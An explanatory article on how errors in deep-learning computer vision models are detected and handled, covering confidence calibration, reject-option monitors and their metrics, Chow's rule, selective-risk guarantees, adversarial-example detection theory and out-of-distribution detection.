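# Handling failures in deep-learning computer vision models: how faults are detected and what is done about them

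## What counts as a failure, and what can be done about one

Computer vision is the part of computer science that deals with getting information from images. Its main tool since the early 2010s has been the deep neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Engineers train the network by running it on a large collection of images that people have already labelled with the right answers, while a procedure automatically adjusts the weights until the outputs mostly match those answers. The trained network, or model, is then used on new images. Every such model sometimes makes mistakes, whether it is used to detect pedestrians for cars, look for disease in X-rays or identify animals in wildlife photographs.

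### What a vision model puts out

*Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to measuring the quality of image analysis, divides model outputs into four kinds. A classifier gives one or more labels to a whole image. An object detector draws a box around each object and labels the box. Semantic segmentation gives a class to every pixel, so the road is one region and the sky is another. Instance segmentation also outlines each object separately, so two overlapping cars are marked as two objects.

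Underneath the labels are numbers. A classifier computes a raw score $z_i$ for each class $i$ on its list, and a last step called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The model's label is the class with the largest $p_i$, and that value is commonly used as the confidence score, which should be higher when the prediction is right. An object detector gives each box such a score, and its engineers choose a cut-off so that boxes scoring below it are removed from the output.

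The formula cannot output "none of these". *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a frog shown to a classifier whose only labels are cat and dog. The two scores still add up to one, and the classifier returns the label with the higher score. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes always returning a prediction as a drawback of machine learning in general. A wrong label has the same format as a correct one and often a similar score.

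How useful the score is depends partly on its calibration. In a well-calibrated model, predictions with a score of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. Earlier generations of neural networks were overconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared older and newer image classifiers and found that, on familiar images, three newer designs (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) are right more often than their scores imply. ConvNeXt labelled 86.2% of the test photographs correctly, but its scores differed from its actual accuracy by about nine percentage points on average. The Vision Transformer, an older design, labelled 81.8% correctly, but its scores were off by about four points.

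Calibration, however, only describes a model's scores on average. A model that gives every image a score of 0.9 and is right nine times in ten is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help identify the images it gets wrong. A faulty case can also look normal from the outside. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes one for aircraft, in which the image looks valid and the output is numerically confident, but the features that the model's final stage relies on are missing from its internal activity.

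### Failure and fault

A failure is an output that does not meet the requirements of the task. A fault is whatever caused the failure, and is therefore what needs repair. The distinction comes from software engineering, and Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) apply it to vision models in *Faulty or Ready?*, an interview study of practitioners. A fault in ordinary software is typically a mistake in the code, but in a vision model it may be a gap in the training images, a badly chosen network design or a poor training procedure. None of these produces an error message.

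Whether an output counts as a failure depends on the requirements of the task. For example, the standard measure of the quality of a detector's box is intersection over union, the area that the predicted box shares with the true box divided by the total area that the two cover. Most applications accept a box at 0.5 or above, but Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, required 0.7 for a model that locates runways for landing aircraft. A box that scores 0.6 is therefore a success in most applications but a failure in runway detection.

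Failures also differ in severity. A car that mistakes a 30 speed-limit sign for a 20 will hold up the traffic behind it, but one that mistakes a stop sign for a 30 may kill someone. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) uses these examples to show that an evaluation misses this difference when it counts every wrong label the same.

### Where a failure can be noticed

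At the narrowest level, a failure is a single wrong prediction, such as one incorrect bounding box on an image. To act on it in time, a system needs some signal that the prediction may be wrong while the model is in use, when the correct answer is not available.

The next level is the failure group, a set of images with something in common on which the model errs unusually often. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) built a classifier to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, using 2,597 images from an older archive of patients without the disease and 535 from a newer, mixed collection. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on patients with and without COVID-19, was 88.6%. The classifier was right on every test image from the older archive, but in the newer collection, the one that resembled real practice, it reported COVID-19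 in 40% of the patients who did not have it. This problem would not have been visible in the overall figure or in any single X-ray.

At the widest level, a failure can affect a whole setting in which a model is used, such as a hospital, a country or a season. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) reports that a model for automatic wildlife cameras, trained on images from the United States, fell to 81.8% accuracy on Canadian images of the same species. Such a drop is easy to measure with correct answers for a sample of the new images, but in normal operation there are usually none. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) points out that some changes in the images do not harm a model, so detecting a change is not enough to show that accuracy has fallen.

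### Why models go wrong

Some images do not contain enough information to show which class they belong to. Guérin and colleagues brightened small photographs step by step, and they question whether one picture of a dog, washed out at the strongest setting, still shows a dog. Ambiguity can also arise when examples of two classes look alike. Hendrickx and colleagues note that more training data does not remove such ambiguity.

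Another cause is distribution shift, a difference between the training images and the images the model receives in use. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), gives the example of a pedestrian detector trained only on summer images, which may miss people in winter coats. The detector still has the right label for these people, but they look different from those in its training images. Fog, darkness and a faulty camera sensor can have the same effect.

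Models also pick up irrelevant cues. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) shows a photograph of a ski mask against the Alps that a model labelled "ski", although it contains no skis. The COVID-19 classifier relied on text printed on the X-rays. In controlled tests in *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model that takes both images and text reported an absent object in 56 to 65% of cases because its usual surroundings were present.

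A cue like this may go unnoticed for a long time because it works until the setting changes. A fixed wildlife camera, for example, photographs the same background repeatedly, and the model learns to associate that background with the species seen there. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) cites work by Beery, Van Horn and Perona showing that tests on new images from the same cameras substantially overstate accuracy at new locations.

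A model can also fail on objects it has no label for. Cityscapes, a widely used set of street images, has 19 training classes and none for dogs, so a model limited to those classes cannot correctly label a dog crossing the road. Yan and Elger (2026), in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, report that models with a fixed list of classes often mislabel unexpected obstacles or miss them entirely.

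A model can label an image correctly even when the image is unlike its training data. Such images are called out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, and much research has gone into detecting them. In the brightening experiment, the model labelled 93.7% of the original photographs correctly, 80.4% at double brightness and 37.9% at four times the original brightness. A monitor that rejected every image at double brightness would discard about four correct labels for each wrong one, and it would accept the wrong labels on 6.3% of the original photographs. The exception is an object outside the list of classes, which the model cannot label correctly.

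### The possible responses

The simplest response to a suspect output is to reject it and have a person examine the image instead. This works well when the decision can wait. A radiologist can read the scan later in the day, and the model still saves time if rejections are few. Rejection is much less suitable for driving. Ferreira and colleagues warn that returning control to a human driver can be hazardous when the situation requires a fast reaction.

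When no person can step in, the system needs a fallback for rejected predictions. It might switch to a backup sensor or a simpler controller, or brake. Sometimes a coarser label is enough, such as "vehicle" when the model cannot tell a car from a truck. Ferreira and colleagues caution that emergency braking may be unsafe on a motorway, and that for many visual tasks it is hard to design a simple controller that does not depend on a learned model.

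Operators can also restrict a system to its operational design domain, the stated conditions in which it is meant to work. For the runway detector of Dario and colleagues, these include clear daylight, no fog or rain, and one fully visible runway with distinctive markings. Some of these conditions are easy to check without the model, for example from the aircraft's position. The restriction does not address errors that occur inside the domain.

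To correct the fault in a model, engineers collect images of the kind it got wrong, have people label them and retrain the model. This takes time, does not help with the current image, and can damage abilities the model already had. The last resort is to withdraw the model, which may be the only reasonable choice when failures are frequent and nobody can find the fault. Ferreira and colleagues do not include withdrawal among the recovery mechanisms they review, all of which assume that the system stays in service.

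Rejecting an output and switching to a fallback only requires detecting the failure, but a lasting correction usually requires someone to understand it as well. Whether detection alone is enough depends largely on what can replace the rejected output and how often that replacement is needed.

### Measuring a monitor

A monitor is a component that watches a model's inputs, inner activity or outputs and accepts or rejects each prediction. Since the model is either right or wrong, there are four possible outcomes:

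| | Monitor rejects | Monitor accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Model is wrong | Error caught (safety gain) | Error missed (residual hazard) |
| Model is right | False alarm (availability cost) | Correct output used |

The three named measures come from Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, who defined them broadly, in terms of everything that happens to the system after a prediction. Dario and colleagues reduce them to counts. Let $f(x)$ be the model's output for image $x$, $y$ the right answer, and $m(x)=1$ a rejection. Over $n$ test images:

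$$\text{safety gain} = \tfrac{1}{n}\,\#\{f(x)\neq y,\ m(x)=1\}$$

$$\text{residual hazard} = \tfrac{1}{n}\,\#\{f(x)\neq y,\ m(x)=0\}$$

$$\text{availability cost} = \tfrac{1}{n}\,\#\{f(x)=y,\ m(x)=1\}$$

Suppose a model labels 1,000 images and gets 100 of them wrong. The monitor rejects 60 of the wrong predictions and 90 of the correct ones. The safety gain is 60/1,000, or 0.06, the residual hazard is 40/1,000, or 0.04, and the availability cost is 90/1,000, or 0.09. The safety gain and the residual hazard always add up to the model's error rate, which is 0.10 here.

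Much of the literature instead reports coverage and selective risk. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the prediction is accepted, here 850 out of 1,000, or 85%. Selective risk is the error rate among accepted predictions, here 40 out of 850, or 4.7%, down from 10% without the monitor. A monitor that rejected 150 images at random would catch about 15 errors and leave the error rate at 10%.

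Most monitors compute a score and compare it with a threshold. In the simplest version, which *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) sets out, the score is the largest class probability, and the system rejects any prediction that falls below the threshold. Raising the threshold catches more errors and discards more correct outputs. With the same invented model, three settings might look like this:

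| Threshold | Wrong rejected | Right rejected | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 | 20 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 95% | 7.4% |
| Middle | 60 | 90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 85% | 4.7% |
| High | 85 | 250 | 0.085 | 0.015 | 0.25 | 66.5% | 2.3% |

Going from low to middle catches 30 more errors but adds 70 false alarms, a little over two for each extra error caught. Going from middle to high catches 25 more but adds 160 false alarms, more than six for each. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how serious a missed error is compared with a false alarm, which the monitor's score cannot be used to determine. A false alarm can itself be dangerous, for example when a drone has to make an emergency landing and the monitor wrongly rejects the only safe spot in view.

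The table also doesn't show what happens to the rejected images. Suppose a person labels all 150 images rejected at the middle setting. If the person makes no mistakes, 40 errors remain in the full thousand. If the person gets one in ten wrong, the total is 55, and the system's overall error rate is 5.5%, higher than the selective risk of 4.7%.

Some of the evidence on how well these methods work comes from mathematical proofs, benchmark tests, and experiments with monitors and repairs. In the tests and experiments, researchers usually have the correct answers available. The rest of the evidence is closer to actual use and comes from interviews with practitioners, clinical studies of medical models, and investigations of vehicle accidents.

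## What can be proved about detecting and correcting errors

The best of the three threshold settings in the last table depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with a rejection. C. K. Chow worked out the optimal choice in 1970 for when the amount of harm from each is known. Later proofs cover cases where it is unknown, as well as deliberate attacks on the model and images that differ from the training data.

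### Chow's rule

Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer cost nothing and a rejection cost $c$. The value of $c$ covers whatever happens after the rejection, such as a radiologist's time. For an image $x$, let $\eta_y(x)$ be the true probability that the right label is $y$, given everything visible in the image. A system that answers $y$ is wrong with probability $1-\eta_y(x)$, so its best answer is the most probable label, and the expected cost of that answer is $1-\max_y \eta_y(x)$. Rejecting is cheaper when

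$$1-\max_y \eta_y(x) > c, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \max_y \eta_y(x) < 1-c.$$

The average loss over all images is the average of the losses on single images, so choosing the option with the lower loss for each image also gives the lowest average loss.

With $c = 0.2$, the system should reject whenever the highest true probability is below 0.8. If an image shows a dog with probability 0.7, answering "dog" has an expected loss of 0.3, which is more than the loss of 0.2 for rejecting. At a probability of 0.9, the expected loss from answering is only 0.1, so the system should answer.

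A value of 0.2 also means that one error is as bad as five rejections, so extra rejections are worthwhile if more than one in five prevents an error. In the earlier example of 1,000 images and 100 errors, the low threshold leaves 70 errors and 50 rejections, for a total penalty of 70 + 50 × 0.2 = 80. The total is 70 for the middle threshold and 82 for the high one. The middle threshold is the best of the three for any $c$ between about 0.14 and 0.30.

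The rule does not require exact probabilities. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, point out that with two classes and $c = 0.2$, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 for "yes" lead to the same decision, since both are above 0.8. It is enough to determine whether the probability is above 0.8, below 0.2 or in between. They also require $c$ to be below 0.5. With two classes, the more probable label is right at least half the time, so rejecting with a penalty of 0.5 or more is never better than choosing that label.

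In practice the true probabilities are unknown, so the system has to use a confidence score instead. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of satellite and aerial image classification, shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

### Rejecting an answer or reversing it

Suppose a monitor picks out a group of images on which a two-class model is wrong with frequency $e$. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of $c$, the average loss per image is $e$ if the system keeps the model's answers, $c$ if it rejects them, and $1-e$ if it reverses them. Rejecting is better than keeping when $e$ is above $c$, but reversing is better than keeping only when $e$ is above one half. With $c = 0.2$, the best choice is to keep the answers when the model errs on up to 20% of the group, reject them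 between 20% and 80%, and reverse them above 80%.

Suppose a monitor flags 100 images, and a binary classifier is wrong on 40 of them. Keeping the classifier's answers gives 40 errors, and reversing them gives 60. If each rejection counts as 0.2 errors, rejecting all 100 answers is equivalent to 20 errors. In this case the monitor is useful for detecting errors, but using it to correct them would do harm.

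The same thing happens in the earlier example if the model has two classes. At the low threshold, the monitor rejects 50 answers, of which 30 are wrong. Reversing all 50 would reduce the model's errors from 100 to 90. At the middle threshold, 60 of the 150 rejected answers are wrong, and reversing all 150 would raise the model's errors from 100 to 130.

A model that always gave the most probable label would never be wrong more than half the time on any group of images that a monitor could select using the images alone. If a monitor finds a group on which a model is wrong more often than that, the monitor is using information in the images that the model ignores or uses incorrectly. For example, a classifier that relies on text printed on X-rays might be wrong that often at a hospital that prints the text differently.

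Correction is even harder with many classes. Suppose the true probabilities for an animal are dog 0.4, wolf 0.3, fox 0.2 and coyote 0.1. The model answers "dog", and a perfect monitor reports that this is wrong. The remaining probabilities, rescaled to add up to one, are 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17, so the best replacement, "wolf", is wrong half the time. Chow's rule with $c = 0.2$ rejects this input. If the monitor's report were the only information and there were 1,000 classes, a guessed replacement would be right with probability 1/999. If the object's true class is not on the list, every replacement is wrong.

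Object detectors have a similar problem. Knowing that a predicted box overlaps too little with the true one is not enough to work out where its edges should be. If a detector misses an object altogether, it produces no box that could be rejected.

### A guarantee from a labelled sample

Chow's rule needs a value for $c$, the penalty for rejecting an image, which can be hard to set. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of deciding how much to penalize an autopilot for disengaging. In its method, the user instead chooses the highest acceptable selective risk (the error rate on accepted images), and the algorithm looks for a threshold that meets this limit while accepting as many images as possible.

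The algorithm needs a trained model, a confidence score and a sample of $m$ labelled images that the model was not trained on. It sorts the images by score and tries a threshold. Suppose $n$ images score above the threshold and the model gets $j$ of them wrong. The true error rate could be higher than $j/n$ because the sample may have been lucky, so the algorithm computes an upper bound $b$ by solving

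$$\sum_{i=0}^{j}\binom{n}{i} b^i (1-b)^{n-i} = \delta.$$

The left side is the probability of seeing at most $j$ errors if the true error rate were $b$. The user sets $\delta$, the tolerated chance that the guarantee fails. With no errors, the equation reduces to $(1-b)^n=\delta$. For $\delta = 0.001$, seeing no errors in 100 accepted images guarantees only that the error rate is below 6.7%, while seeing none in 1,000 guarantees that it is below 0.7%.

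If the bound is below the target, the algorithm tries a lower threshold to accept more images. Otherwise, it tries a higher one. Each step halves the range of candidate thresholds, so 5,000 images take 13 steps. The algorithm divides $\delta$ by the number of steps because each step adds another chance that an unrepresentative sample will make the bound too low. Geifman and El-Yaniv prove that all the bounds then hold simultaneously with probability at least $1-\delta$.

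They tested the method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and on ImageNet, a large collection in 1,000 classes. With $\delta = 0.001$, some of the results were:

| Test | Target error | Measured error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.9% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2% | 1.9% | 21.3% |
| ImageNet | 2% | 1.6% | 25.9% |
| ImageNet | 5% | 4.7% | 48.8% |
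| ImageNet, right label among the top five | 2% | 1.9% | 59.4% |

These networks are old, and a more accurate model could accept more images at the same target. The proof requires no assumptions about the model or the quality of the score. If the score is poor, the bounds still hold, but coverage falls, or the algorithm may find no threshold that meets the target.

The guarantee covers only the average error over accepted predictions. A model can meet a 2% target overall and still fail on most images of a rare disease.

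The guarantee also assumes that the labelled sample and the later images are drawn independently from the same distribution. Suppose 1% of the accepted images in the sample were taken at night, and the model errs on half of those but on only 0.5% of the rest. Its selective risk, the error rate on accepted images, is about 1%. If night images later make up half of the accepted images, the risk rises to about 25%, even though the model and the threshold haven't changed.

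One remedy is to weight each labelled image by how much more common such images are in use than in the sample. In the example, night images would count about fifty times as much. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) uses these weights to extend a guarantee on selective risk. The method requires covariate shift, meaning that the mix of images may change but the probability of each label for a given image stays the same.

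Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, consider how to guarantee both a maximum error rate and a minimum coverage under covariate shift. Without the coverage guarantee, a system could meet the error limit by rejecting nearly every input. They prove that if the importance weights are unknown, and the only restriction on them is a limit on their size, no procedure can achieve the best rates possible with known weights, however much data it has.

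The practical version assumes that the shift changes only the proportions of groups fixed in advance, and it issues no certificate when the data do not support one. In 1,024 simulated settings, a version given the exact weights issued certificates in 583, while the practical version issued them in only 8 and so was rarely useful. None of those certificates was wrong.

### Deliberate perturbations

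An attacker can make a model mislabel an image by changing it so slightly that a person sees no difference. Such images are called adversarial examples. Because it is hard to build a classifier that labels them correctly, many researchers have tried to build detectors that reject them instead. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that building such a detector is not much easier than building such a classifier.

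Here, a detector is a classifier that can also reject an image. It is robust on an image at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels the original correctly and either rejects or correctly labels each altered version within $\epsilon$. A classifier that cannot reject is robust only if it labels every such version correctly. Distance can be any measure that satisfies the triangle inequality, such as the largest change to any single pixel.

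Suppose a detector rejects or mislabels a share $\alpha$ of ordinary images and fails to be robust at $\epsilon$ on a share $\beta$. Tramèr shows how to turn it into a classifier that never rejects, mislabels at most a share $\alpha$ of ordinary images, and fails to be robust at $\epsilon/2$ on at most a share $\beta$.

The new classifier runs the detector on the image it receives, $\hat{x}$. If the detector gives a label, the classifier returns it. If the detector rejects the image, the classifier searches all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label. If it finds none, it guesses a label.

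To see why this works, suppose the detector is robust on an original image $x$, and an attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ to $\hat{x}$. The search always finds an image, because $x$ itself is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image $x'$ first, but $x'$ is also within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$, so it is within $\epsilon$ of $x$. The detector never gives a wrong label within that distance, so the label of $x'$ is correct.

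The converse also holds. A classifier that is not robust at $\epsilon/2$ on a share $\beta$ of images can be turned into a detector that fails at $\epsilon$ on at most the same share. The detector rejects an input if the classifier gives a different label to any image within $\epsilon/2$ of it. Suppose the detector accepts an image $\hat{x}$ at distance $\epsilon$ from an original on which the classifier is robust. The point halfway between them is within $\epsilon/2$ of both. The classifier labels that point correctly because it is close to the original, and $\hat{x}$ must have the same label because the detector accepted it. The drawback is that the detector also rejects ordinary images on which the classifier is right but not robust.

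The same relationship exists in error-correcting codes, which protect messages against noise. Suppose a sender transmits 000 for "no" and 111 for "yes". If one or two digits flip, the receiver gets something like 110, which is neither valid message, and can therefore detect the error. But choosing the nearer valid message gives the right answer only if just one digit flipped.

Both of Tramèr's constructions are inefficient because they require searching every image within a given distance, which is not feasible for a deep network. But they need no extra training data, and the evidence he reviews suggests that robustness is limited mainly by data rather than by computing power. He therefore used the theorem as a plausibility check on 14 published detectors. For each one, he worked out the robust classifier that its reported results would imply and compared it with the best one known at the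 time.

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the reported results implied a classifier far better than any that existed. One detector's results implied a classifier with 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 images under attack, when the best known classifier reached 30% against attacks of the same size. The main reason for such strong results was that most developers had tested their detectors only on a fixed set of attacks, not on attacks designed to get past them. Other researchers later broke many of the detectors.

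Results for detectors and classifiers whose robustness has been proved closely match the theorem. On CIFAR-10, the best such classifier was provably robust on 39% of images at one perturbation size, and a detector was provably robust on 37% at twice that size. The theorem does not extend to visible stickers placed on an object, because the usual way of measuring their size does not satisfy the triangle inequality.

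If a system can reject images, it can withstand small deliberate changes about twice as large as it could otherwise, but this does not avoid the difficulty of classifying the images correctly.

### Learning to recognise unfamiliar images

A monitor for out-of-distribution (OOD) images usually has to learn from familiar images alone, because nobody can collect examples of everything that might turn up. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which extends a 2022 paper, examines when this is possible. It defines the task as learnable if some algorithm, given enough familiar images, can perform as close as desired to the best available detector, whichever of the permitted kinds of unfamiliar image later appears.

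Detecting unfamiliar images is not learnable in general if they can look the same as familiar ones. Suppose a grey blur could be a cat, which is in the training data, or a fox, which is not. Whether the model should accept the image depends on how common foxes are when the model is in use, and a training set without foxes contains no information about that.

Fang and colleagues prove that detecting unfamiliar images can be impossible even when no image is both familiar and unfamiliar. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) extend this result to any kind of detector and any number of training images. Any finite set of training images is compatible with infinitely many ways of dividing the remaining images into familiar and unfamiliar. If a detector accepts images that fall between the training images, it may accept unfamiliar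 ones, but if it rejects them, it may reject most of the familiar ones.

The task becomes learnable if there is a known minimum distance $\tau$ between familiar and unfamiliar images. The detector can then accept every image within $\tau$ of a training image and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar image and wrongly rejects fewer familiar ones as the training set grows. Garov and Chaudhuri show that this always works with enough training images, but the number needed can be fixed in advance only if the familiar images also lie within a region of known size. They obtain similar results when the two kinds of image can be arbitrarily close, provided the probability of either kind changes smoothly from one image to the next.

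These conditions are plausible for some uses. A chest X-ray model should have no trouble detecting that a holiday photograph doesn't belong, and Fang and colleagues' positive results cover images with clearly different content and style. The conditions are less plausible when the unfamiliar images resemble the expected ones, as with a fox among cats. Fang and colleagues conclude that different settings need different detectors because no single one will work everywhere.

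### Two hospitals with the same images

No number of unlabelled images is enough on its own to determine how often a model is wrong overall in the setting where it is used.

A model looks for a disease in X-rays and reports it whenever it sees a shadow. Of 1,000 patients in the training data, 400 are sick. Half of the sick patients have a shadow and none of the healthy ones do. The model misses 200 sick patients, an error rate of 20%. It then goes into use at a new hospital, where 400 of 1,000 X-rays show a shadow. Two explanations fit this change:

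| | The disease is more common | Shadows are more common |
|---|---|---|
| What stays the same | Half of the sick have a shadow | A quarter of patients without a shadow are sick |
| Sick patients with a shadow | 400 | 400 |
| Sick patients without a shadow | 400 | 150 |
| Healthy patients | 200 | 450 |
| Model's error rate | 40% | 15% |

The two cases differ only in their true labels. The X-rays, the model's scores and its internal activations are identical, so any monitor that uses only these makes the same decisions in both. More X-rays would give a more precise estimate of the share of shadows but would not show which explanation is right.

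Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove the general result in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Without assumptions about the classifier, its accuracy in a new setting can be determined only if the training data, the new images and the assumptions about the shift together allow just one possible probability for each label given each image. Anyone who knew those probabilities could also build the best possible classifier, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as solving the original task. Either explanation in the table would be enough if the hospital knew it was true, but the hospital would have to learn that from something other than the images, such as a report of an epidemic. Methods that estimate accuracy without labels, including one that Garg and colleagues propose, all rely on some such assumption.

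In the same example, the model calls 600 patients healthy. If the disease is more common, 400 of these answers are wrong, and reversing them all would cut the errors to 200. If shadows are more common, 150 are wrong, and reversing them all would raise the errors to 450. With each rejection counted as $c = 0.2$ of an error, rejecting all 600 counts as 120 errors, which is fewer than keeping or reversing them would give in either case. A hospital that does not know which case applies can therefore safely reject these answers but has no basis for correcting them.

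*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) studies algorithms that receive labelled training data and unlabelled data from a new setting, then either reject all the new data or return a classifier guaranteed to have nearly optimal error. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gives efficient algorithms of this kind for some classes of network. The guarantee is relative to how well a single classifier could do in both settings, so it offers little protection if the relationship between images and labels has changed.

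The direct solution is to label some of the new images. About 400 random images are enough to estimate a model's overall accuracy to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. Separate guarantees for every class require far more labels. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that return a set of plausible labels instead of one. One such guarantee is that the set contains the right label at least 90% of the time for every class, with 95% confidence that this holds for all classes at once. By the paper's formula, using a threshold to exclude any label from the set then requires at least 57 labelled images per class when there are 10 classes, and 101 per class, or 101,000 in total, when there are 1,000. Thresholds close to the ideal ones need more, and halving the permitted inaccuracy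 roughly quadruples the number of labels.

### What remains open for ordinary errors

Tramèr's theorem does not show that detecting ordinary errors is as hard as correcting them. His construction relies on an altered image having a correctly labelled original close by. An image of a pedestrian whom a model misses because of a winter coat has no such original. Under his definition of robustness, rejecting any ordinary image also counts as a failure, so the definition does not distinguish ordinary errors that the detector catches from those it misses.

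A perfect monitor that could check any proposed label for an image could also be used to correct errors. The system would try each label on the list until the monitor accepted one. With 1,000 classes, this would take at most 1,000 checks and would always find the right label if it was on the list. This does not work if the monitor can check only the model's own answer, unless there are just two classes, in which case rejecting one label means the other is right. Detecting ordinary errors may therefore be much easier than correcting them, but none of these proofs shows how much easier it is on real photographs.

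Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare monitors with an ideal one that rejects every wrong answer before any right one. For a model with accuracy $a$, the ideal monitor accepts no errors at any coverage up to $a$. At a higher coverage $k$, the accuracy of the accepted answers is $a/k$. In the example with 1,000 images and 100 errors, the ideal monitor's selective risk is 5.3% at 95% coverage and zero at 85%, while the invented monitor's is 7.4% and 4.7%.

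A model can use a confidence score to decide which images to leave unanswered. Its accuracy on the rest can fall short of what it would be if the score ranked every right answer above every wrong one, and this gap is provably at most the sum of several terms. One term comes from images that are ambiguous in themselves, which no monitor can resolve from the image alone. Others come from the limits of the model, from a score that ranks some wrong answers above right ones, and from the finite number of test images. In practice, imperfect training and distribution shift also add to the gap.

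Recalibrating a model's confidence scores does little to help a monitor catch more errors. Common methods stretch or compress the scores but rarely change their order, so a monitor that accepts a fixed share of images rejects nearly the same ones as before. To catch more errors while accepting the same share, a monitor needs a score that ranks the images differently, for example one that uses more of the model's internal activations or combines several models. How well any such score ranks real errors has to be measured on labelled test images, because the true label probabilities are unknown.

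## Benchmark tests of detecting a single wrong prediction

To benchmark error detection, researchers run a trained classifier on labelled images it has not seen before. They mark each prediction as correct or wrong and compute its confidence score without using the labels. A good score is higher for correct predictions than for wrong ones, so a monitor that rejects the lowest-scoring predictions removes many errors and few correct predictions.

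### How the scores are computed

The most common score is the highest softmax probability, which stands in for the true probability in Chow's rule.

The energy score uses the same raw scores $z_i$ but does not turn them into probabilities:

$$E(x) = \log \sum_i e^{z_i}$$

Some papers put a minus sign in front. Suppose a classifier gives these raw scores to three images:

| Image | Cat | Dog | Fox | Highest softmax probability | Energy score |
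|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.84 | 4.17 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 5 | 0.84 | 8.17 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.49 | 4.72 |

Images A and B have the same softmax probability, but B has a much higher energy score because all its raw scores are higher. This difference is useful if unfamiliar images tend to produce low raw scores for every class. The drawback is that image C also has a higher energy score than A, even though the classifier cannot separate cat from dog in C and so is wrong about half the time on such images.

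Other scores measure disagreement. Engineers can train several copies of a network, called an ensemble, from different random starting points and average their probabilities. If three copies give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the average is 0.6, well below the first copy's 0.9. Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar effect from one network by running it repeatedly on the same image and randomly switching off some of its internal units each time. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, switched off each unit with a probability of 10% and averaged ten passes.

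Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, vary the image instead of the network. They apply six mild changes to each image, one at a time, including a two-degree rotation and a slight increase in brightness. Their score combines how often the predicted label stays the same with how little the confidence changes.

Distance scores use the network's features, the list of numbers that its second-to-last layer computes for each image. Images that the network treats alike have similar features. The Mahalanobis distance compares an image's features $e$ with the average features $\mu_c$ of the training images in each class $c$, and takes the smallest result:

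$$d(x) = \min_c\,(e-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(e-\mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the features vary within classes. A gap of 4 adds 16 to the distance in a direction where training images typically vary by 1, but only 0.16 where they vary by 10. TrustScore, a simpler method, divides the distance to the nearest training image of any other class by the distance to the nearest one of the predicted class. If these distances are 6 and 2, the score is 3. If they are 2 and 4, the score is 0.5, and the prediction is suspect.

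A second model can also learn to predict the first one's errors. ConfidNet is a small network that takes the classifier's features as input and estimates the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. If the classifier gives "cat" 0.7 and "dog" 0.3 for a picture of a dog, the softmax score is 0.7, but ConfidNet should output 0.3. Classifiers make few errors on their training images, so the second model has few examples of errors to learn from. The network that Guérin and colleagues used mislabelled only 127 of its 50,000 training images.

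### Scores that consult a vision-language model

Some newer scores use CLIP, a model that turns images and short texts into lists of numbers. OpenAI trained it on 400 million captioned images so that an image and a matching text get similar lists. CLIP can therefore classify an image without further training, by comparing the image's list with the list for each class name and applying softmax to the similarities.

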